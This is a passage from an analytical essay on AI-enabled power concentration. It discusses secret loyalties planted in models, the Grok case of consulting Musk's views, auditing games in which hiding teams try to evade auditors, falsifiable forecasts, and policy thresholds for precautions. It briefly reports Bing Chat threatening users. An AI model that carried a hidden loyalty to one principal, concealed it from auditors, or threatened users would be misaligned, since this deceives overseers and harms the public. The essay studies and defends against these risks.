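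These observations don't show that anyone intended the behaviour. xAI had an interest in an innocent explanation, but Willison had reached the same one before the company published it. The explanation also fits the details, because a model that looks for its maker's view when asked "who do you support" would plausibly behave differently when asked what other people should think. Someone planting a loyalty would want it to appear in both cases. Outsiders haven't seen Grok's training data, so they can't rule out that someone deliberately encouraged the behaviour, but nothing in the case suggests it.

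Grok's searches for Musk's views were visible to anyone who opened its reasoning, and users noticed them within days of the release. xAI hadn't documented the behaviour, and The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports that the company hadn't published a system card, the technical description that AI companies usually release with a new model. That is poor disclosure, but someone deliberately building in a hidden loyalty would hardly have left the searches visible.

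Kwon and colleagues cite Grok as a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views, which overstates how regularly Willison found it did so. Their summary also defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intentionally caused. Grok didn't have one by that definition, and they acknowledge that xAI called the behaviour unintended.

Grok's behaviour matters for interpreting future audits because it suggests that a model can come to favour its company's owner by accident. If one in ten models without a planted loyalty did so, finding this favouritism would multiply the odds of a planted loyalty by at most 10, even if every model with a planted loyalty showed it. An auditor would need more specific evidence, such as an attempt by the model to conceal the favouritism.

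### How serious the threat is

Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties are a neglected threat that becomes more important as people give AI more work. They point to models that support military targeting, write software, and increasingly help to build their own successors. They also think the threat is tractable, partly because a secret loyalty, unlike a flaw that arises by accident in training, is meant to serve a particular principal.

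The fullest case for optimism is that hidden loyalties are easier to look for than goals that emerged by accident, which could be almost anything. The plausible principals are mostly executives, officials and governments, and auditors can test for favouritism towards each of them. The main drawback is false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of names, checking 25 people produces at least one false alarm 22 percent of the time, and checking 2,000 people produces about 20 false alarms. Auditors would need a stricter second test to separate these from real loyalties. The tests could also miss a narrow loyalty that appears only after an unknown signal, even if its principal is on the list.

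A government could also have models from rival developers check one another's work, and then investigate any disagreement, since a single plotter is unlikely to have corrupted several companies. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their evaluation tools from independent sources. Cross-checking works as long as the rivals' models are nearly as capable as the suspect one. If one developer had a long lead, its model could produce work that no other model could check.

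A person who plants a hidden loyalty in a model also takes risks that are absent when flawed training produces one by accident. Someone has to give the order, which may leave a record, and the fear of prison may stop them from trying. A single discovery could expose the plotter as well as the model. But a plotter can also study the auditors' methods and adapt.

The value of these advantages depends on who the plotter is. If it is a foreign hacker or a lone employee, the company's own staff can check the logs, restrict access and call in auditors. But Forethought thinks that leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk, and a chief executive might control the logs, choose the auditors and decide what they see. To address this, Kwon and colleagues recommend that companies restrict even executives' access to the training process. The optimists have the better case if a company does this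 and outsiders can confirm it. If the executive can waive the rule, defenders lose most of their advantages, though outsiders can still test the released model.

### From laboratory models to a determined insider

These experiments are laboratory demonstrations on the ladder of evidence. They show that people can plant hidden behaviour and that auditors sometimes miss it, but not that anyone has planted it in a real product.

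An insider would have several advantages over the teams that prepared these models. The insider could spend months practising against the company's own audit. Taylor and colleagues barred their hiding team from training models to defeat tools that examine internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a single behaviour in a finished model may leave traces that a more thorough method would not. Most of the models in these games were much weaker than those of late 2026.

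Other differences favour real auditors. They could have far more than a few hundred hours and far better AI than Claude Haiku 4.5, and they could look at how the model treats millions of users. An insider also has to hide the loyalty from colleagues and make sure it survives later training, which developers continue after a model's release. The experiments don't show which set of differences matters more.

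A larger auditing game could come much closer to settling the question. The hiding team would work on a current frontier model with all the access a chief executive has, and would know the auditors' methods in advance. Outside auditors would examine a mixture of loyal and innocent models, some of the latter with accidental habits like Grok's. If they caught about 150 loyal models in a row and cleared nearly all the innocent ones, the assumption that a planted loyalty could stay hidden would be very weak. If they did no better than chance, even with full access to the models and their training data, a clean audit would not be evidence that a model is innocent. The hiding team might also fail to build a broad loyalty that worked as intended, which would count against the long-running plots in Forethought's scenario.

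Such a game would be expensive, and it would produce the kind of model people fear. In the discussion of the summary, one of Kwon's co-authors suggests that researchers could publish what they learn from such models without explaining how they made them. Researchers would also have to repeat the game as AI improved, because better AI would help both sides and nobody knows which it would help more.

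## Forecasts, and how to state the claim so that it could fail

An auditing game has a definite result because the team that prepared the models knows which ones are loyal. But the claim about AI and power is mostly about future AI, which nobody can test this way yet. Supporters and critics therefore rely on forecasts, which are useful as evidence only if people can later tell whether they were right.

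### What makes a claim falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Karl Popper made this the test of a scientific theory in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it, since the next one could be black.

Popper pointed out that a claim that something exists can be proved but not disproved. Finding one black swan proves that black swans exist, but nobody can prove that there are none, because nobody can search everywhere for all time. "AI could let a small group seize power" is a claim of this sort. It mentions no country, date or type of AI, so even a century without such a seizure wouldn't contradict it. The forecast "A group of fewer than 25 people will take unlawful control of the US government by the end of 2035" would be false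 if this hadn't happened by that date.

It is harder to tell when a conditional claim has failed. Forethought's argument has the form "if AI becomes good enough, a few people could take over", which is false only if AI becomes good enough and a takeover still isn't possible. If such AI never arrives, the claim remains untested. If AI arrives that beats top experts at hacking and persuasion but not at weapons development, and nobody could use it to take over, a supporter can answer that the AI wasn't good enough yet. Sceptics can protect their claims in the same way, because a prediction that institutions will adapt to powerful AI can't be shown to be wrong until powerful AI exists.

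Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to refute, because a 23 percent chance is compatible with the event either happening or not happening. Popper recognised that no finite set of results strictly refutes a statement about probability, so scientists have to decide in advance which results they will treat as too improbable to accept. This works for a coin that people can toss a thousand times, but not for the world falling under the control of a few people, which can happen only once.

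### Dates, thresholds and a judge

A claim about the distant future becomes testable when its supporters state what should happen sooner if it is true. Each of these predictions needs a date, a threshold for success, and a judge whom both sides accept and who can see the relevant facts. The predicted event should also be less likely if the claim is false. "AI will write better software in 2028" fails this last requirement because nearly everyone expects it.

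Such predictions may settle more than present-day facts would. In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used AI models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts and mostly differed over forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer on the optimistic side, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, agree about the state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The analysis covers only what guests said on one podcast, but the dispute about concentrated power seems similar.

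Even a dated forecast may be impossible to judge. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This forecast concerns AI acting for itself, but a claim about a human plotter could take the same form. The forecast has a date, November 2027, and a condition that people could roughly check, but it lacks an observable threshold, because nobody can see whether an AI could overthrow a government unless it tries. Christiano could fix this by naming a substitute, such as a set of military and hacking exercises that the AI would have to win, and an institute to run them.

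In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that all such warnings were wrong. thezvi argues that forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton at 99 percent.

One quiet year is only weak evidence against a forecast of upheaval. Suppose one forecaster gives upheaval in 2027 a 1 in 3 chance and another gives it 1 in 100. A quiet year has a probability of 67 percent according to the first and 99 percent according to the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.67. An eventful year would multiply them by 33. But if both repeat their predictions every year, five quiet years multiply the odds by about 0.14, which is much stronger evidence against the first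 forecaster.

### The 23 percent estimate

The estimate by nonplus, published on 26 November 2026, is the most explicit attempt to quantify the larger claim. It gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if superintelligence arrives this century and its developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The author describes the ranges around the numbers as wide.

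Most of the 23 percent involves a head of government. Routes through company leaders alone come to about 8 percent, mainly because their own governments could stop them.

People may quote the 23 percent without its conditions, which makes the danger look larger than the author's own reasoning implies. The unconditional figure is

P(control by a few) ≈ 0.23 × P(superintelligence this century) × P(alignment solved, if it arrives)

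The inputs below are hypothetical.

| Reader | Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Control by fewer than 25 people | Of which company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about both | 95% | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| In between | 80% | 60% | 11% | 4% |
| Doubtful about both | 30% | 50% | 3.5% | 1% |

The readers in the first and last rows agree about politics, but their estimates differ by a factor of five. The formula leaves out worlds without superintelligence, but giving a few people a 1 percent chance of control in those worlds would add less than one percentage point in any row. The formula also assumes that if alignment fails, AI ends up in control instead of people.

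Nobody can score an 11 percent forecast of a takeover this century until the century ends, unless a takeover happens sooner. Spread evenly over the remaining years, 11 percent is about 1 in 640 each year, so a year without a takeover is almost no evidence against the forecast. The outcome would also be hard to judge, since it is unclear whether a council of 24 that cannot rule without 10,000 engineers counts as 24 people in control.

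The reasoning behind the estimate is easier to test than the number. The essay ends with the questions that would most change its author's estimates, and the 8 percent for company leaders already depends on whether governments notice and restrain powerful companies, which people can observe. In late 2026, SpaceX gave no substantive response when a senior member of Congress asked for a briefing on the satellite limits in Ukraine, which should raise the figure slightly. Also in late 2026, at least some AI companies apparently stopped their code-breaking research when the NSA asked, which should lower it. Neither event involved a company trying to take over.

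### What expert surveys measure

Surveys draw on the judgement of many people instead of one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

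The panel gave "power centralization" an average 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 25 percent). The average fell to 11 percent in a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Nearly a quarter of all the experts named power centralization among their three greatest worries, behind only weapons and cyberattacks.

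The 18 percent does not directly support nonplus's 23 percent, because the two numbers measure different things. The survey defined its risk as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits and greater inequality. It counted the harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of global democratic collapse. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so an AI monopoly that overcharged its customers for a few years could qualify. Part of the 18 percent may therefore be evidence for the claim about markets.

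The time periods also don't match. An event with an 18 percent chance in every five-year period would be about 94 percent likely within 70 years. The panel would then be far more alarmed than nonplus, who estimates only 23 percent even assuming that superintelligence arrives. The panel was more likely thinking of a smaller event.

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They acknowledge that outcomes at the same level of their severity scale may not be equally bad, since a permanent dictatorship is arguably far worse than a million deaths, and that experts may have imagined different precautions when they answered the second question. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between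 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

A survey like this is good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the few researchers who wrote the main reports. It is weak evidence of how likely a coup is, because the experts have no more experience of AI-enabled coups than anyone else. Reading one another's reasons may have corrected misunderstandings, but it also made the experts' answers less independent.

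### The case against such numbers

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a systematic objection to probabilities of AI catastrophe. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe. Physicists can predict an asteroid's path from a reliable theory, but no such theory exists for AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue gives a government no good reason to adopt one person's number over another's. They also argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare.

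For example, suppose one forecaster gives events of a certain kind a 23 percent chance, another gives them 10 percent, and the first is right. It would typically take about 40 independent events before the results favoured the first forecaster by 20 to 1, but for control of the whole world there can be at most one.

*We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where there are no cases from which to work out the odds. It treats existential threats as uncertain. In its view, people may still attach percentages to them, as AI leaders do, as long as everyone understands that the figures express personal confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has given 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10 to 25 percent.

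*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, criticizes the scenarios behind people's estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. One example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of whether AI could cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought extinction by deliberate global heating plausible because AI might secretly produce enormous quantities of greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. A scenario can depend heavily on what its author assumes AI can hide, and this is just as true of scenarios about secret drone armies.

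These criticisms seriously weaken the 23 percent estimate, because it depends on personal judgement at every step. They do less to weaken an estimate for a coup in one country, because the list of past coups at least supplies a starting point. A personal estimate is also more informative than a phrase like "a real possibility". Readers can see from nonplus's numbers that the author considers heads of government more dangerous than company leaders, and can check whether the reasons support that ranking.

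### What forecasting records show

A good record would be the best reply to the critics, and forecasters of AI progress have records. Their errors were mostly underestimates of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

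Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

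This record should change some estimates of the chance of a coup but not others. Suppose two people each gave a coup a 1 percent chance in 2024. If one did so because she thought AI would stay weak for decades, that reason no longer holds and she should raise her estimate. If the other thought soldiers and courts would hold firm against any plotter, however good the AI, he has little reason to change his.

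People who predicted AI progress well may not predict politics well. AI capability has tended to follow fairly steady trends, and new benchmark scores come out every few weeks, so forecasters get regular feedback. A coup is sudden and depends on the decisions of a few people, who may change their plans when they hear the forecast. A warning that a chief executive is about to seize power could lead the government to stop the attempt, making a good forecast look wrong.

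Political forecasters have a poor record over long periods. Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. He later found that ordinary people chosen for their accuracy could forecast world events well, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A political forecast for 2028 can be backed by a track record, but none exists for forecasts as far out as 2100.

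### Exercises and simulations

In a tabletop exercise, people play presidents, generals and company heads in an imagined crisis, and an umpire decides what follows from their choices. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 of these while preparing *AI 2027*. Facilitators of another game about AI races, *Intelligence Rising*, published an account of 43 sessions in 2024.

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) provides evidence that role-playing can predict what people do. Green asked different groups to forecast the outcomes of six real conflicts. Role-players were right 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent, and people using unaided judgement 28 percent. The role-players seem to have gained from having to respond to one another's moves, as plotters and their opponents must.

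Green's exercises used conflicts that had already happened, so the powers of each side were a matter of record. In a game about AI, the designers decide how good each side's AI is, how quickly robots can replace soldiers and whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty. A game that begins by giving one company overwhelming AI can't show that a company will get it. Such games are better evidence about whether people would attempt a takeover or notice one, though a player who seizes power in a game risks nothing.

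Organisers can also steer the result of an exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do. The exercise had revealed a weakness nobody had planned for, but its official outcome was no longer evidence about who would win.

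Computer simulations have the same dependence on their designers. The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* builds a quantitative model that puts more than half of the probability on a stable autocracy, and promises to list ways it might be wrong. The model's inputs include a McKinsey estimate that current technology could automate 57 percent of American working hours, and Anthropic researchers' expectation of nearly complete automation of office work by 2027 or 2028. It uses a range for robots to reflect uncertainty. None of these inputs measures whether unemployed voters lose control of their government, so the author had to supply that connection, and the result depends on it.

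Designers could make both methods more convincing by testing them on past events. A model of how automation affects democracy should, if started in 1970, roughly reproduce what happened to the industrial democracies afterwards. An exercise could use a disguised version of the 1991 Soviet coup and record how often the coup fails across groups of players. Until designers do this, both methods are closer to arguments than to measurements, because they can reveal unnoticed consequences of their starting assumptions but can't show that those assumptions are true.

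### One loose claim, rewritten

Cotra gave her essay the subtitle "The leading AI company could gain unprecedented power", and similar statements about company heads are common. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that supporters of the wider claim are split over whether to worry more about the head of an AI lab or a head of state. A typical loose version of the claim about company heads would be "The head of an AI company could use its AI to take over the country." It has no date, and because it says only "could", no observation would refute it.

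Someone who believes this might happen in the United States in the early 2030s should be willing to make predictions like these. The thresholds and judges are suggestions, and the judges would have to agree to serve.

1. By the end of 2028, a frontier developer will release a flagship model that fewer than 50 people helped to design, train or test. METR, the research organisation that measures AI abilities, would judge this from staff records and training logs. If the prediction fails, a plotter would probably still need many engineers who could refuse or talk, so a secret loyalty would be harder to plant. The failure wouldn't show that AI can't do the work, since a company might keep people involved out of caution.

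2. By the end of 2028, one developer will have stayed at least a year ahead of every rival for six months. The research organisation Epoch AI would judge this, with access to unreleased models, because the gaps of a few months visible today cover only released ones. LeCun predicts the opposite, arguing that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, so this is a prediction on which the two sides could bet. If it fails, rivals would have AI good enough to check the leader's models or help to resist it, and the exclusive access that Forethought fears would look much less likely.

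3. By the end of 2029, inspectors will find that the chief executive of a leading developer can obtain an unrestricted copy of its best model without anyone else's approval. Britain's AI Security Institute could do the inspection. Success would be weak evidence for the claim, since a careless company might allow this without anyone planning a coup. If the inspectors tested every leading developer and found that none allowed it, that would be fairly strong evidence against the route through a lone executive. If no company let them in, the prediction would remain untested, and nobody should count it for either side.

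4. By the end of 2030, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, will report that a major military command couldn't carry out its main war plan for a month without one company's AI. If auditors look and find working alternatives, the executive couldn't disable the armed forces just by withdrawing a service, and would have to defeat them. An executive who had secretly corrupted the military's AI might still not need to.

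5. By the end of 2031, a frontier developer will have defied a lawful written order from the American government about its AI for 90 days, without a court's permission. Three retired federal judges, chosen jointly by a supporter and a sceptic, could decide from public records. If the government issues such orders and the companies obey, that supports nonplus's reason for rating company leaders as the smaller danger. If it never issues one, the failure shows very little.

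The claimant should also say in advance how much each failed prediction would change the estimate. Suppose the claimant gives a takeover by a company head an 8 percent chance this century, half of it in the early 2030s and half later, and that each of the five predictions has a 50 percent chance of coming true if a takeover is possible in the early 2030s and a 10 percent chance otherwise. If judges could settle all five and all five failed, the chance of an early takeover would fall from 4 percent to about 0.2 percent, while the chance of a later one would stay at roughly 4 percent. The total would fall from 8 percent to about 4.4. In practice it would probably fall somewhat less, because one cause, such as slow AI progress, could make several predictions fail together.

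A claimant who still wanted to say 8 percent in 2032 would need new evidence, or would have to admit that the forecast had never covered the early 2030s. The sceptic should likewise accept that if all five predictions came true, the same assumptions would raise the probability of a takeover in the early 2030s from 4 percent to over 99 percent. Few people would accept so large a change from five related events, so both sides should agree, before the first result comes in, on how closely the predictions depend on one another.

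## Acting before the evidence is complete

A supporter and a sceptic who agreed on those five predictions would have to wait until the end of 2031 for the last result. Governments and companies have to decide on safeguards sooner, and they can do so without settling whether the claim is true. Just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, a legislature can require AI companies to keep records without believing that any of their executives is planning a coup.

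### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a harm if nobody takes precautions, and H the size of that harm. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the harm. Without it, the expected loss is pH. With it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − r)H. The precaution is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

p > C ÷ (rH)

Suppose a coup would do $30 trillion of harm, equal to a year of the country's output. This figure and those that follow are hypothetical. Outside audits and record-keeping at every frontier developer might cost $1 billion over ten years and remove 5 percent of the harm. They would be worth it if the chance of an AI-enabled coup were above about 0.07 percent. Nationalising the leading AI companies and slowing their work might cost $1.5 trillion and remove half the harm, so it would be worth it only if that chance were above 10 percent.

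On these figures, a reader who puts the chance of a coup at 0.3 percent and one who puts it at 8 percent should both support the audits and oppose nationalisation, even though they disagree strongly about the claim.

The result depends on r as much as on p. An audit that always misses hidden loyalties has an r of zero and is a waste of money however likely a coup is. Some precautions have other benefits, which reduce C. Security strong enough to stop a chief executive from tampering with a model would also hinder foreign spies, and might be worth paying for even if the chance of a coup were zero.

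### When the harm is enormous

One objection to the formula is that a large enough H would justify almost anything on almost no evidence, because the threshold falls as H grows. Someone who thinks a coup in the leading AI country would end in permanent rule over the world might make H a hundred times larger, which would lower the threshold for nationalisation from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him later. Pascal doubts the promise, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

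The probability p and the harm H must describe the same event. Combining the probability of a coup in one country with the harm of permanent world rule mixes up two claims, the second of which is less likely.

A remedy can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If it adds a probability s of the same harm, the condition becomes

p > C ÷ (rH) + s ÷ r

Suppose nationalisation removes half the risk but gives one president control of the best AI, which adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a coup. The second term is then 6 percent, however large H becomes. If H is enormous, money hardly matters, but that is no reason to prefer a drastic remedy over inaction if both could end in dictatorship.

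Governments must also divide limited money and attention among many warnings, so a measure that passes the threshold may still be a poor choice if another would prevent more harm with the same resources. The formula also adds up a measure's burdens regardless of who bears them. Imprisoning twenty executives because one of them might someday plot a coup could pass the threshold and would still be wrong.

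### What courts require

Courts have long had to decide who should bear the risk of a mistake, and they require stronger evidence for more serious actions. Judges rarely attach numbers to the American standards, which are the best known, but C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to do so in a survey published in 1982. The percentages below are rounded averages from that survey, except for the balance of probabilities, which by definition means more than half. The last column gives suggested equivalents for action against an AI company.

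| Standard | What it allows | Probability | Comparable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Police briefly stop and question someone | 30% | Investigators question an executive |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 45% | Investigators search the executive's files |
| Balance of probabilities | Damages in most civil cases | Over 50% | A court fines a company for hiding an incident |
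| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | A court bars an executive from the company's models |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | Prison for planting a secret loyalty |

The last standard follows from the same reasoning as the action threshold. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

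These standards work better in the middle of the range, where a government acts against a particular person or company, than at either end. A disclosure rule that covers every large developer is not an accusation against any of them, just as a routine health inspection is not an accusation against a restaurant, so a legislature needs only a sensible reason to pass one.

Nationalisation is the most drastic step, yet American law doesn't require proof of wrongdoing for it either. Congress could buy an AI company against its owners' wishes if it paid them fairly. The main legal limit is on who can order it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. That limit is especially important here, since a president who could seize AI companies on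 his own authority would himself be in a position to concentrate power through AI.

Most legal standards concern things that have already happened. Psychiatric commitment is a closer precedent because it rests partly on a prediction that someone will do harm. Courts require strong evidence for it, and the patient can ask for release later. A court order suspending a company's use of a model could work the same way, with an expiry date and a new hearing before any renewal.

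### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The writing group included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought as well as Sayash Kapoor, a critic of catastrophe forecasts, so people on both sides recognise the dilemma. The report has no separate chapter on concentration of power. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, told the news site Transformer that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or politicians gets less attention than it deserves (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

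Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding evidence can be a way to delay action. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades insisting that the science was too uncertain to act on. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

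Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence at low cost. They list 15 process measures, including third-party risk assessments, incident reports and a public register of models. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

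Casper and colleagues mainly criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that highly committal policies need strong evidence. They object that its proposals were vague and that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but it holds up. In the example above, justifying nationalisation takes a probability 150 times higher than justifying audits does.

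Supporters of evidence-based policy have since moved closer to their critics. They now want governments to speed up evidence gathering through testing before a model's release, public disclosure, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outside researchers, whose tests can breach a company's terms of service. They also recommend agreeing in advance how to respond to particular findings, which people can do even if they disagree about whether those findings will ever appear.

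The remaining disagreement is mostly about measures between the two extremes, such as a temporary ban on releasing a model. The history of tobacco is a weak guide to these because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings were right. Warnings can also be wrong, as in 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. It stopped after reports that some of them had developed a paralysing illness.

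### The cost of a false alarm

Responding to a false alarm about a coup could waste money and, worse, help concentrate power. In an interview published as *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, argues that the usual remedies for AI risk would cause the concentration they are meant to prevent. He objects to keeping the best AI in a few closely guarded hands, and compares AI to the printing press. He cites a papal decree of 1501 that demanded control over printing because it could spread evil as well as useful books, which Naam thinks mainly protected the Church's own power. He prefers several competing companies, with freely downloadable models as a further check, and wants people to use rival AI systems to test one another.

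Naam's argument is strong against a single national AI project, and Forethought largely agrees, advising governments to avoid centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. The argument is weaker against reporting rules and audits, which don't directly reduce the number of developers, though a heavy burden could drive out small ones. Broad access also wouldn't stop a head of state who commanded an obedient robot army. Naam says he would change his mind if there were evidence that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That evidence would concern rogue AI, so it wouldn't settle whether the risk from human plotters justifies tighter control.

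The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, illustrates his concern. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order might stop a chief executive's plot. But the president can fire the secretary, so a president could also use the order against a company that refused to help him. The order would be much safer if it lapsed within days unless a court confirmed it.

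The government can already restrict access in other ways. On 12 June 2026 it blocked non-citizens from using two of Anthropic's strongest models through an export control directive, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

People who want more power can also use accusations of plotting to get it. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including thousands of judges and prosecutors, for alleged links to the plotters. The coup attempt was real, but the purge reached far beyond the soldiers who took part and removed many of the people who might have checked the president. An AI company could accuse a rival of planting a secret loyalty in its models, and the rival would lose customers before anyone could disprove the accusation.

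An alarm should lead to another test before any punishment. If an audit catches 60 percent of secretly loyal models and wrongly flags 20 percent of innocent ones, an alarm raises the probability that a model is secretly loyal from 5 percent to only about 14 percent. That justifies a second audit, but it is below even the judges' figure for reasonable suspicion.

### The cost of waiting

The action threshold compares acting now with never acting. A government can also wait for better evidence, and whether that is wise depends on whether the evidence would come in time. Let e be the probability that, if the danger is real, clear evidence of it appears while the measure would still work. A government that waits saves C if the danger turns out not to be real, but it suffers the whole harm if the danger is real and the evidence comes too late. Its expected loss is

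p × e × (C + (1 − r)H) + p × (1 − e) × H

Acting now has the lower expected loss when

p > C ÷ ((1 − e)rH + eC)

With the same hypothetical costs as before, the thresholds are:

| Chance that evidence comes in time | Audits and records | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.13% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 53% |

If plotters could hide until they had permanent control, the chance of getting proof in time to act is low, and waiting for it is close to deciding never to act. Forethought adds that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, so it recommends putting them in place before AI can help much with a coup. The chance of timely proof is much higher if a popular president openly fills the government with loyal AI.

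Audits and records are therefore also useful because they can raise e. If they raised it from 50 to 90 percent, the threshold for immediate nationalisation would rise from 18 to 53 percent. A sceptic who fears drastic government action has a good reason to support audits and records, since they make it safer to wait. Remedies can be irreversible too. A legislature can easily repeal a reporting rule, but it would be much harder to break up a national AI project that had absorbed every private one.

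### Measures that produce evidence

Four such measures are directly relevant to the claim. Reports on internal AI use could reveal that a company has a much stronger model than it sells, or that AI has replaced the staff who might object to an order. Outside audits could find that a model has a hidden loyalty, or that an executive has unrestricted access to it. Logs of the instructions people give to AI systems could show who ordered what. Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that employees will report what they see.

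By late 2026 American law covered some of this, mostly at state level. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage risks from internal use. They must also report serious incidents and send the state's emergency office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

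Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, present California's AI law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because companies disclose evidence and officials can check it. Late changes weakened the law. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made the summaries on internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the summaries could become a formality that hides real warnings.

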